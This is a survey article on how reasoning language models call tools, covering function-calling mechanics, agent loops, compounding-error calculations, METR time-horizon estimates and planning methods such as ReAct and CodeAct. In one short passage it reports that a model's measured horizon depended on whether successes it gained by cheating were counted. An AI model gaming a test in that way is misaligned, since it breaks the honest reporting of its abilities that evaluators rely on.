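# Tool use in reasoning language models since 2024: how they choose tools and next steps, and how reliably

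## How a language model calls a tool, and what was possible in 2024

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes the next token, which may be a word or a piece of one, from the text so far, adds it, and repeats until the reply is complete. On its own, it cannot look up today's weather, because its training data ended before today, and it cannot send an email, because it only produces text. Tool use overcomes both limits. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and other software carries it out and returns the result to the model as more text.

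*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as any outside program that a model uses by writing a function call and its arguments. The survey sorts tools by what they do. Perception tools, such as a clock or a weather service, bring in information. Action tools change something, for instance by posting a message to a website. Computation tools, such as a calculator or a translator, work out a result. The categories overlap, since one database query can read records, alter them and do arithmetic. The distinction matters when a call is wrong, because a mistaken refund loses money, while a mistaken lookup usually wastes a little time.

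### One call from start to finish

OpenAI's *Handling Function Calls with Reasoning Models* (2025) gives a small example with o4-mini. OpenAI is the company behind ChatGPT, and o4-mini is one of its reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer or act. In the example, a user has been asking about Olympic host cities, and the model has replied that London is the coldest. The user then asks for the coldest city's internal ID, which the model cannot work out by reasoning because it is stored in a private database.

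Along with the question, the model receives a tool schema, which consists of the tool's name, description and argument list. The tool here is named `get_city_uuid`. According to its description, it fetches a city's ID and is only for cases where the user needs one. Its only argument, `city`, must be a string of text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the company's Claude models never receive the code behind a tool, only the schema and whatever result comes back.

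The schema reaches the model as ordinary text. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, the API (the interface through which outside software uses the model) inserts the schemas into the system message, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input. It writes them in a syntax the model was trained on. The schemas take up room in the context, the limited stretch of text the model can work from at one time, and the developer pays for them as input.

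o4-mini's response to the question contained no message for the user. It consisted of a block of hidden reasoning and this request:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "name": "get_city_uuid",
  "arguments": "{\"city\":\"London\"}",
  "call_id": "call_Mx6pyTjCkSkmASETsVASogoC"
}
```

The user's question did not mention London. The model filled in the argument from earlier in the conversation.

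Nothing has happened in any database yet. Now the harness takes over, which is the software around the model that runs its tool calls and returns the results. It reads the arguments, finds the function with the matching name, runs it, and sends this back:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_Mx6pyTjCkSkmASETsVASogoC",
  "output": "London ID: 816bed76-b956-46c4-94ec-51d30b022725"
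}
```

The `call_id` matches the result to its request, which is necessary when several calls are open at once. The model then runs again with the result in its context, and this time writes an ordinary sentence giving the user the ID.

The database in this example does not exist. The function behind the schema makes up a random ID each time it runs, and o4-mini passed the random ID on as London's. When the user later said the IDs had been updated, the model looked them up again and reported a new set of random strings. This is not really a fault in the model, which had no way to check the IDs. But it shows how much the model depends on the harness, which controls what appears in the result field.

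After every result the same choice comes round again. The model can write another call, or it can write to the user, either to answer or to ask for something it lacks. The harness distinguishes only between a response that contains a call and one that does not. Lambert, in *Tool Use and Function Calling*, a textbook chapter, gives the loop in about ten lines of code, which come down to this:

```
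repeat:
    response = model(context, schemas)
    if response contains no tool call:
        return response to the user
    add response to context
    for each call in response:
        add the result of running it to context
```

If a function crashes, or the model names a function that does not exist, the harness in OpenAI's example returns a short error message as the result of the call. The model can then read the message and try something else.

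A trajectory is the full sequence of reasoning, calls, results and messages in one attempt at a task. Trajectories get long quickly. When the user in the same example asked for the IDs of every Olympic host city of the past twenty years, and which of those cities had Olympic news in 2025, o4-mini made eighteen calls one after another, first nine ID lookups and then nine web searches, in an order no programmer had specified.

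On a follow-up question about Summer Games hosts only, o4-mini left out Paris because, according to the summary of its reasoning, the city "hasn't hosted yet". Paris hosted in 2024, and the eighteen-call trajectory had included it. The model made no call for Paris, so its answer covered four cities instead of five. Every call it did make was valid. A harness can report a call that fails, but it cannot detect that the model has left out a call it should have made.

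### What the model decides and what the harness fixes

Saying that a model "decides" to call a tool is shorthand. The model computes each next piece of text from its hidden state, a vector of numbers built up from the text so far. A tool call begins when the model produces the marker that opens a call instead of the start of an ordinary sentence. Several later experiments look for signs of that choice in the hidden state before it appears in the text.

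Around this the developer can set limits, some of them quite tight. The settings below come from the guides of OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Matter | Default | What the developer can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools exist | The developer supplies the schemas | A narrower list of permitted tools for one request |
| Whether to call a tool | The model decides | No calls, or at least one call |
| Which tool | The model decides | One named tool |
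| Arguments | The model writes them | Argument names and types that must match the schema |
| Calls per response | None, one or several | At most one |
| When to stop | When the model writes a response without a call | A cap on the number of rounds |
| Whether a call runs | The harness runs it | Any check or refusal the developer programs |

A tool call that matches the schema has the right form, but its values can still be wrong. If a weather tool accepts only "celsius" or "fahrenheit" as units, the model cannot pass "kelvin", but it can still pass the wrong city. OpenAI therefore advises developers not to leave a decision to the model when their own software already has the answer. For example, if a program already has the order number, its refund function should not take the order number as an argument.

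Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that the API forces a tool call by writing the opening of the model's reply, so the model goes straight into the call without explaining it first, even if instructed to. The API returns an error if a developer combines a forced call with extended thinking, Anthropic's name for private reasoning before a reply. A developer who wants one of these models to reason before acting therefore has to let it decide whether to act.

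Step limits depend on who runs the loop. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, where one request from the developer can trigger several searches in a row. When the model reaches that loop's cap, the API returns the unfinished work and marks the turn as paused, and the developer's software can send it back for the model to continue. For tools that run on the developer's side, the developer writes the loop and has to add any cap. The sample loops that OpenAI and Lambert publish don't include one.

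There is also a practical limit on how many tools to offer a model at once. In March 2024 Wang and colleagues reported that systems with five to ten tools put them all in the prompt, while systems with hundreds first searched for the most relevant ones. Models have improved a lot since then, but the advice is still similar. OpenAI's current guide recommends, as a soft suggestion, offering fewer than twenty functions at the start of a turn. OpenAI also provides a tool that lets the model find and load the rest when needed.

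### The state of things in 2024

The loop is older than reasoning models. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) divides its history into three overlapping periods. In 2022 and 2023, researchers mostly described the tools in the prompt of an already trained model. In 2023 and 2024, they turned to supervised fine-tuning, further training in which the model imitates example trajectories. From 2024 on, they increasingly used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks itself and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Lambert suggests that, roughly, imitation teaches the format of a call and the basics of picking a tool, while reinforcement learning suits tasks with many steps, where the score arrives only at the end.

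In some early designs, the tool's result replaced the call in the model's text. Wang and colleagues describe this basic pattern, which goes back to a 2023 system named Toolformer. The model writes "It is", then a call to a weather tool, and once the tool has run the text reads "It is sunny". In the loop above, both the call and the result stay in the context, so the model can look back over what it has already tried. Without that record, a chain of eighteen calls would be hard to manage.

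For most of 2024, the models that used tools were ordinary chat models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. When they reasoned between calls, it was largely because they were prompted to, often in the style of ReAct, a method that alternates written thoughts with actions. Fine-tuning on example trajectories could strengthen this behavior. The thoughts were plain text that anyone running the system could read.

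On 12 September 2024 OpenAI (2024) released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), a research post published the same day, reports that large-scale reinforcement learning taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, GPT-4o solved 13 percent of the problems and the reasoning model solved 83 percent. But o1-preview had no tools. In ChatGPT it could not browse the web or accept uploaded files. The version for developers lacked function calling, OpenAI's term for tool calls, so developers that autumn had to choose between a model that reasoned well and one that could act. OpenAI expected GPT-4o to be more capable for many common uses in the near term.

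On 25 November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. It was meant to replace the custom connection that every new data source had needed until then (Anthropic, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). Under MCP, the owner of a data source writes one small program, called a server, and any application that follows the standard can connect to it. Anthropic supplied ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and the Postgres database, among others.

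*Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (Willison, 2024) described the protocol's first working version on the day it appeared. Claude's desktop application started the servers as separate programs on the user's computer and exchanged structured messages with them. Each server provided a list of its tools, along with resources (content to load into the context) and prompts (reusable templates). When the model wrote a call, the application passed it to the right server and returned the result to the model.

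With MCP, the model still received schemas and wrote requests, but a user could now attach a tool that nobody had in mind when the model was trained. The model had to work out how to use it from its name and description. Lambert concludes that makers of openly released models must train them to cope with whatever tools users connect. The standard also spread beyond its inventor, and OpenAI, a direct competitor, later joined its steering committee, according to OpenAI's *New tools and features in the Responses API*.

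In December, OpenAI (2024) gave a limited group of developers access to o1-2024-12-17, a version of its reasoning model o1, the successor to o1-preview. This version supported function calling and had a setting for how long the model should think before answering. The table of test results published with it has no entry for o1-preview in the two rows for tool-using agents, as one would expect of a model that could not call tools. A reply in the developers' forum thread *When o1, o1-preview, or o1-mini supports tools?* confirms that the September models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, still did not support function calling around the time of o1's release.

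Developers using OpenAI's models therefore had access to a system that combined trained reasoning with tool calls for about two weeks of 2024. With few exceptions, studies of tool use from that year tested chat models working from prompts or from example trajectories, so their failure rates describe those models.

### Reasoning between the calls

On 16 April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, its first reasoning models that could use and combine every tool in ChatGPT, including web search, Python and image generation (OpenAI, 2025). They learned both how and when to use tools through reinforcement learning. The system card, a safety document released with the models, describes tool use within the chain of thought (OpenAI, 2025). For example, a model can crop an image, search the web or run Python partway through its reasoning, then continue from the result.

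OpenAI describes a user asking how this summer's energy use in California will compare with last year's. The model can search for utility data, write code for a forecast, draw a graph and explain the result. If the first search finds little useful information, it can try another. Lambert calls o3 a substantial jump in multi-step tool use, but traces the idea of combining reasoning with action to ReAct.

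At first, developers had fewer tools than ChatGPT users. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's web search did not yet work with reasoning models through the API, so OpenAI's worked example sent each search to GPT-4o mini, a small chat model. In the eighteen-call trajectory, o4-mini therefore received GPT-4o mini's short reports of what was on the web.

Developers can see at most a summary of these models' reasoning, but they still pay for the reasoning tokens, which also fill the context. When the user in OpenAI's example asked which host city was coldest, the model produced 89 tokens, 64 of them reasoning. Harder problems can take tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, according to OpenAI's current guide to reasoning models.

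When a model's reasoning is private, the harness has to preserve text that its developer cannot read. ReAct-style systems did not have this difficulty because they kept the model's thoughts visible in the transcript. A model carries nothing over from one run to the next except the text in its context. It stops after writing a tool call, and when the result arrives, it starts again from whatever text it receives. If the harness sent back only the call and the result, the model would have London's ID but no record of why it requested the ID, which cities it had ruled out, or what it planned to do next.

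OpenAI handles this by putting the reasoning in an item that the harness can't read but stores and sends back with the tool's result. Alternatively, OpenAI keeps the conversation on its own servers, and the harness refers to it. OpenAI calls keeping the reasoning essential because the model uses it to track the steps it has taken, and warns that the API will return an error if the items are missing. In its release announcement for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI says that preserving reasoning around function calls will improve performance, but it gives no figure for the gain.

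OpenAI's rules on how much earlier reasoning a model should receive have changed. A developer in the forum thread *Responses API Context Management* quotes the older rule from OpenAI's documentation, which let software discard old reasoning except when answering a function call, when it had to include everything since the user's last message. Reasoning was therefore kept through a chain of calls but lost when the user sent another message. OpenAI says it reversed that default with the GPT-5.6 models, which can use reasoning from earlier turns as long as the harness supplies the history. This works only within one family of models. If a developer switches to a different family partway through a task, the API leaves out the old reasoning, and the new model has to continue from the visible messages, the calls and their results.

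## Theory of choosing the next step and of errors that add up

### The formal picture

Reinforcement learning has a standard vocabulary for a system that acts, observes what happens and acts again. Textbooks such as Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) call the situation a state and what the system does an action. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A model with tools fits this scheme with one change. It has no direct view of the state of the world, only the history in its context, so the policy has to work from that:

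```
h(0)    = instructions and the user's request
a(t)    ~ π( · | h(t), tools )      a tool call, or a message to the user
o(t)    = what comes back: a result, an error or a reply
h(t+1)  = h(t) + a(t) + o(t)
R       = score of the whole trajectory, known only at the end
```

The `~` means the model draws its action at random from the probabilities, so two attempts at the same task can differ. The fourth line matters most for long tasks because each result becomes part of the next input. If a lookup returns the wrong ID for London, it stays in every later history.

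The score R is usually a single 1 or 0 for the whole task, so it is hard to tell how much any one call contributed. When o4-mini left Paris out of its answer about Olympic cities, the mistake was a call it never made, but a score of 0 would have counted against every valid lookup it did make. To measure one call's contribution, a researcher would have to go back to the point just before it, try other actions, and finish the task many times from there.

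Training usually settles for something cruder. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, used a common method that draws eight responses to each problem and compares each score with the group's average:

```
advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

If two of the eight responses are correct, each correct one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then uses that one number to make every part of the response more or less likely, so a pointless tool call in a correct response is reinforced with the same weight as the call that found the answer.

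Hand-designed rewards for particular tool calls are also risky. Lin and Xu wanted their model to run code earlier, so they added a small bonus for early code to the score of correct responses. When all eight responses being compared were correct, subtracting the mean score removed the reward for correctness, and dividing by the standard deviation greatly increased the effect of the bonus. This penalized about half of the correct responses for running code later than average, and training collapsed. Lin and Xu avoided the problem by capping the bonus and adding it after those two steps.

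### What a code tool puts within reach

Lin and Xu also offer a proof that tools extend what a model can do at all. It has two parts.

The first concerns information the model lacks. Suppose a solution requires a random string of m bits that only the tool can supply. The model can get the string by calling the tool, but otherwise it has to guess, with a 2^−m chance of being right, or about one in a million for 20 bits. This is correct but not very surprising, since London's ID was also information the model lacked.

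The second part concerns length, and it applies even when the model knows exactly what to do. Let B be the token limit, counting the prompt, the model's text, and everything sent to and from the tool. To check ten million numbers in words, a model has to write something about each one, which takes at least ten million tokens. A Python loop that does the same checks takes a few dozen tokens, and the same loop works for a billion numbers. So for any limit B, some problems are too large to work through in words but still fit when solved with code. Having the tool doesn't limit the model, because it can always ignore the tool and write text.

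A lot depends on the assumptions:

- Both systems use the same language model, and the tool always returns the same correct result for the same call.
- The code stays short as the problem grows, and so do its input and output. One of Lin and Xu's examples is a system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns. The matrix alone has a million entries, so the example only works if the code can load it from outside the prompt.
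- A method counts as reachable if the model has any chance above zero of writing it. That is far from writing it reliably.

The theorem also compares methods rather than answers. A model without tools cannot add the numbers from one to ten million one at a time, but it can get the same sum in one line with the formula n(n+1)/2.

Lin and Xu tested how much this matters on real problems. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 512 of the hardest problems in a mathematics collection, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per response. They compared a version trained to use Python with a text-only version, gave each 256 attempts at every problem, and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The Python version solved about 79 problems (15.4 percent) that the text-only version never solved. It failed on about nine (1.8 percent) that the text-only version did solve, so a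 model that can ignore a tool may still fail on problems that a text-only version solves.

The tool helped most on problems that suit an algorithm, but it still added about nine percentage points at 256 attempts on the most abstract problems. This may be partly because the model used code to test guesses before committing to a line of argument.

### Success over many steps

Code can also replace a long chain of written steps, each of which could go wrong, with a single call. The usual calculation assumes that each step succeeds with probability p, that steps fail independently, and that one failure ruins the task. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability p^n. At 95 percent per step, a task of 20 steps succeeds with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36.

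The formula also runs backwards. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for H, the number of steps a model can complete with a success rate of s:

```
H = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

| Chance that each step goes right | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.36 | 0.006 | 14 |
| 99% | 0.82 | 0.37 | 69 |
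| 99.9% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 693 |

Sinha and colleagues point out that this arithmetic, often cited as a reason for pessimism about long tasks, also means that a small gain in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks feasible. On a test of single steps, a model that goes from 99 to 99.9 percent looks like it is running out of room to improve, but the length of task it can feasibly complete grows tenfold.

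An agent can also notice a failed call and try again, which the simple formula rules out. Let r be the share of errors that the model catches and fully repairs. A step now ruins the task only if it goes wrong and the repair fails too:

```
success over n steps = ( 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r) )^n
```

If a model gets each step right with probability p = 95 percent and repairs a share r = 80 percent of its errors, the chance of a fatal error falls from 5 percent per step to 1 percent. Success over 20 steps then rises from 36 percent to about 82 percent, but it drops back to 37 percent over 100 steps. To succeed 95 percent of the time over 20 steps, the model would have to repair about 95 percent of its errors.

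This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that repairs take no extra steps and that errors can be undone. A model can redo a mistaken search, but it may not be able to reverse a mistaken refund. The calculation also assumes that a repaired error leaves no trace, which is doubtful because the failed call and its result usually stay in the context.

### When errors breed errors

Sinha and colleagues built a task to test whether the chance of an error stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary. A turn counted as correct if the model made the right update, even if the total was already wrong.

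Most of the models made almost no errors on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69.

The drop in accuracy had two likely causes. The context was getting longer, and it was filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy still fell somewhat with an error-free history, so length alone did some harm, but it fell further with every increase in the share of errors. In models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), length did almost no harm, but earlier errors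 still lowered accuracy. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a text full of errors with more errors.

Self-conditioning affects only the calculation with recovery, because in the p^n calculation the first error already loses the task. Suppose the first error, even if repaired, raises the error rate from 5 to 10 percent for the rest of the task. If 80 percent of errors are repaired, the probability of success over 20 steps drops only from 0.82 to 0.77, but over 100 steps it drops from 0.37 to 0.17.

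Switching on thinking changed the result for Qwen3 models, which then kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for a correct answer instead of a plausible continuation, or the models may have approached each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context. If the second reason is right, it is in tension with OpenAI's advice to preserve reasoning between calls, since old reasoning can contain mistakes.

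Telling a model to check its earlier work helped much less. Some models ran out of context sooner, and others made new arithmetic errors while checking. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but that works only when the latest total contains everything the model needs.

The task involved no real tools, so it doesn't show whether the effect occurs in agents. Sinha and colleagues went through annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, looking for cases in which an agent kept repeating or building on its earlier mistakes. They estimate that this happened in roughly 20 percent of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33 percent on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These figures are rough because an agent can repeat a failed search either because of its earlier errors or because it can't generate a better one.

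### A failure rate per minute of human work

It is often unclear what counts as one step in a real task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, avoids the question by measuring a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to each model's success against this human time. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model works.

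Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple model explained these data about as well as METR's own curve. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, however far it has got. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50 percent horizon as the half-life:

```
success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t / T50)
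```

This is the same p^n formula, with n counting minutes instead of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing one task has a 25 percent chance of finishing a task twice as long. The task length an agent can manage at 80 percent success is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 of its 50 percent horizon, or about a third. At 90 percent it is about a seventh, and at 99 percent about a seventieth.

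For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR measured a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. Ord's constant-rate model predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes, which is close to the 15 minutes METR measured, given the noise. Across models, however, Kwa and colleagues found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than the 50 percent ones, while Ord's model predicts a factor of about three. The model fits GPT-5 worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's GPT-5 horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, where the model predicts 44 minutes at 80 percent.

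Human results did not fit a constant failure rate either. People's success rate fell to about 50 percent on tasks of an hour and a half, but was still above 20 percent on 12-hour tasks. Ord writes that a constant failure rate would give 6.25 percent at 12 hours. His squaring rule actually gives about 0.4 percent, so the gap is much wider than he suggests.

### Does the constant rate still hold?

Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which has a second parameter, k:

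```
success on a task of length t = exp( −(t / s)^k )
```

Here s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, as in Ord's model, and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and withdrew the constant rate. With a k of 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is between a sixth and a seventh of the 50 percent horizon, which is roughly the ratio for GPT-5.

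The same curve can appear even if agents never become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each task. It then succeeds on 73 percent of one-hour tasks. If all tasks shared one constant failure rate, that would imply 8 percent success on eight-hour tasks. The actual figure is 36 percent, because the agent still completes most of the eight-hour tasks in the easier half. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of this kind is always compatible with a failure rate that rises within each task, however precisely METR measures the curve.

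There is good evidence that tasks of equal length do differ this much. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all those tasks had the same failure rate and each was run six times, as METR now does, all six runs should have the same outcome on only about 3 to 7 percent of tasks, not two thirds.

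Repeated runs can help show whether the failure rate changes within a task. If the rate is constant within each task, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long, even when tasks differ in difficulty. If the rate falls within a task, the task on which one run has that same chance of success is more than twice as long, and if the rate rises, it is less than twice as long. Some benchmarks directly report the chance that all k attempts succeed, called pass^k.

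Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. In METR's older dataset, the evidence pointed to a rising rate for the five strongest models. In the newer dataset, it pointed to a rising rate for three of five models, but for none of ten when the comparison was restricted to tasks with timed human attempts. Nobody has verified the test's assumptions that runs are independent and that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length.

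Even a clearly rising rate would not necessarily mean that errors add up, because difficulty for an AI may grow faster than the time a human needs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly grows as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs steeply. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like the rating of a chess opponent, instead of modeling the task as a chain of steps. In its simplest form, this model puts the 80 percent horizon at exactly a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, the same ratio METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

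So the constant rate works as a rule of thumb near the 50 percent horizon but not at the high reliability most users need. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, yet the Weibull curve gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times shorter than METR's.

### METR's latest estimates

The horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The second estimate has a wide 95 percent interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had few tasks that long. By May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

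Scoring had become a problem too. In June METR (2026) reported that the horizon it measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored successes that came from cheating. The horizon was 11.3 hours if they counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

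On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months for models released between 2019 and early 2025.

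The trend is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. However, a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR's original suite consists of well-specified tasks that software can score, so a working week on the chart means a week of that kind of work. The update added tasks that call for judgment, such as designing a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

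## Experiments comparing ways to plan

In the formula p^n, n is the number of steps a model has to get right, which depends on how the model plans as well as on the task. A model can choose each call after seeing the previous result, plan all its calls in advance, backtrack from bad routes and try others, or write a program that makes the calls. Researchers compared these methods between 2022 and 2024, almost entirely on chat models. Anthropic has since tested calling tools from code on much newer models.

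A small task shows how the methods differ. It is simplified from an example in Anthropic's November 2025 post *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*. A manager asks whether Ana went over her travel budget last quarter. The model has three tools: `find_employee` turns a name into an ID and job level, `get_expenses` lists one person's travel expenses for a quarter, and `get_budget` gives the limit for a job level.

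### One step at a time

In ReAct, the model first writes a thought, such as "I need Ana's ID", then calls `find_employee`. When the harness returns ID 41 and the level "senior", the model writes another thought and looks up employee 41's expenses. It gets the budget in a third round, then adds up the expenses and answers. If the first call had returned two people named Ana, the model could have asked the manager which one they meant before continuing.

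In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested the method with Google's PaLM-540B, using prompts that each contained a few worked examples. For comparison, they removed either the thoughts or the calls from the same examples.

| Task | Calls only | Thoughts only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several Wikipedia pages) | 25.7% | 29.4% | 27.4% |
| FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia) | 58.9% | 56.3% | 60.9% |
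| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), best prompt | 45% | not tested | 71% |
| WebShop (simulated shopping) | 30.1% | not tested | 40.0% |

Including thoughts raised scores by about two points on the Wikipedia tasks and by much more on the two tasks that needed longer chains of actions. On HotpotQA, the model did slightly better without tools. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of ReAct's failures there and attributed 47 percent to bad reasoning, including loops where the model repeated the same thought and call. Another 23 percent came from searches that returned nothing useful. None came from invented facts, which caused 56 percent of the failures when the model had only its own reasoning.

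*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for these gains. It concludes that success on tasks like ALFWorld came from the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test task, not from alternating thoughts with actions. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could worsen the results. Resemblance can't fully explain the gains, since the calls-only prompts came from the same examples and scored 26 points lower. But it is a good reason to doubt that the 71 percent success rate would hold on tasks unlike the examples.

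### The whole plan first

A plan-first model writes every call before any of them runs, with placeholders for results it doesn't have yet:

```
#1 = find_employee("Ana")
#2 = get_expenses(#1.id, "Q3")
#3 = get_budget(#1.level)
```

*ReWOO* (2023) divides the work among a planner, which lists the tool calls in advance, a worker, which runs them, and a solver, which reads the plan and the results and writes the answer. This mainly saves tokens, because in a step-by-step loop the model must reprocess the instructions, the tool schemas and the whole history before each new call.

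*ReWOO* also reports that the method holds up relatively well when tools fail. This makes sense because a failed call can send a step-by-step model into a loop, while a fixed plan continues and the solver works with whatever results are available. *Prompt Design and Engineering* (2024) recommends the method where retrieving data is costly or uncertain. The recommendation is sound where retrieval is costly, but uncertainty can also be a reason to avoid a fixed plan. If `find_employee` returns two people named Ana, the plan has no step for choosing between them. The plan above also can't be extended to Ana's whole team, because it would need one `get_expenses` line per person, and the team's members aren't known until a call returns the list.

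### Search with backtracking

Suppose the model passes Ana's name to `get_expenses` instead of her ID. A search method treats this as a dead end and goes back to the point before the mistake:

```
find_employee("Ana")              ID 41, senior
├── get_expenses("Ana", "Q3")     error: unknown ID
│     give up on this branch
└── get_expenses(41, "Q3")        62 expenses
      get_budget("senior")        limit found
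        finish with an answer
```

Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, gave the model two extra functions, one for finishing with an answer and one for giving up. When the model gives up, the harness returns to an earlier point, shows the model what it already tried there, and prompts it to try something different. The search is depth-first, meaning it follows one branch to its end before starting another, so it can stop as soon as one works. The team built this search to produce training data from 16,464 real web APIs.

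Search makes more model calls than a single ReAct attempt, so Qin and colleagues also ran ReAct repeatedly until it had used as much compute, and counted a task as passed if any attempt succeeded. With ChatGPT as the model, one ReAct attempt passed 35.3 percent of tasks, repeated attempts 44.5 percent, and search 63.8 percent. On the tasks with the widest mix of tools, search passed 62.8 percent and repeated ReAct 34.6 percent. Extra attempts therefore explain less than half of search's gain over a single attempt. A likely reason is that a fresh attempt can repeat an earlier mistake, while search prompts the model to avoid it.

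In a larger test, search raised GPT-4's pass rate from 57.2 to 71.1 percent, and ChatGPT with search (64.8 percent) did better than GPT-4 without it. The judge in all these tests was also based on ChatGPT. It agreed with human judges on 87.1 percent of pass decisions, so it may have made some errors, but they probably don't explain a gap of 19 points.

Depth-first search can waste many tool calls on a bad branch. *ToolChain* (2023) instead scores each unfinished path and always extends the one with the best score. Backtracking doesn't undo calls already made in either method, so both suit lookups much better than actions with lasting effects, such as refunds.

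### A program that makes the calls

The model can also write the whole task as code:

```python
ana = find_employee("Ana")
spent = sum(e["amount"] for e in get_expenses(ana["id"], "Q3"))
print(spent > get_budget(ana["level"]))
```

This looks like the plan above with some arithmetic added, but code can also contain loops and conditions, so checking a team of twenty takes only a couple more lines.

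Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) named their version CodeAct in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*. The model sees what each program prints, including error messages, and can then write another, so CodeAct is not strictly a plan-first method. On 17 models, they compared it with tool calls written as JSON (the structured format in the London example) and as plain text.

The first test used single tool calls, where a program has nothing to loop over. Python was the best format for only eight of the 17 models. The newer of two GPT-4 versions did better in JSON, with 83 percent of calls correct, compared with 77 percent in Python. The second test used 82 harder tasks written for the study, most of which needed several calls to several tools. The same GPT-4 version solved 74.4 percent of these in Python, 53.7 percent in text and 52.4 percent in JSON, and it needed about two fewer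 turns per task in Python. Python was best or tied for best for 12 of the 17 models. The exceptions included Claude Instant, which solved 31.7 percent in JSON and 20.7 percent in Python. No open model solved more than 16 percent in any format.

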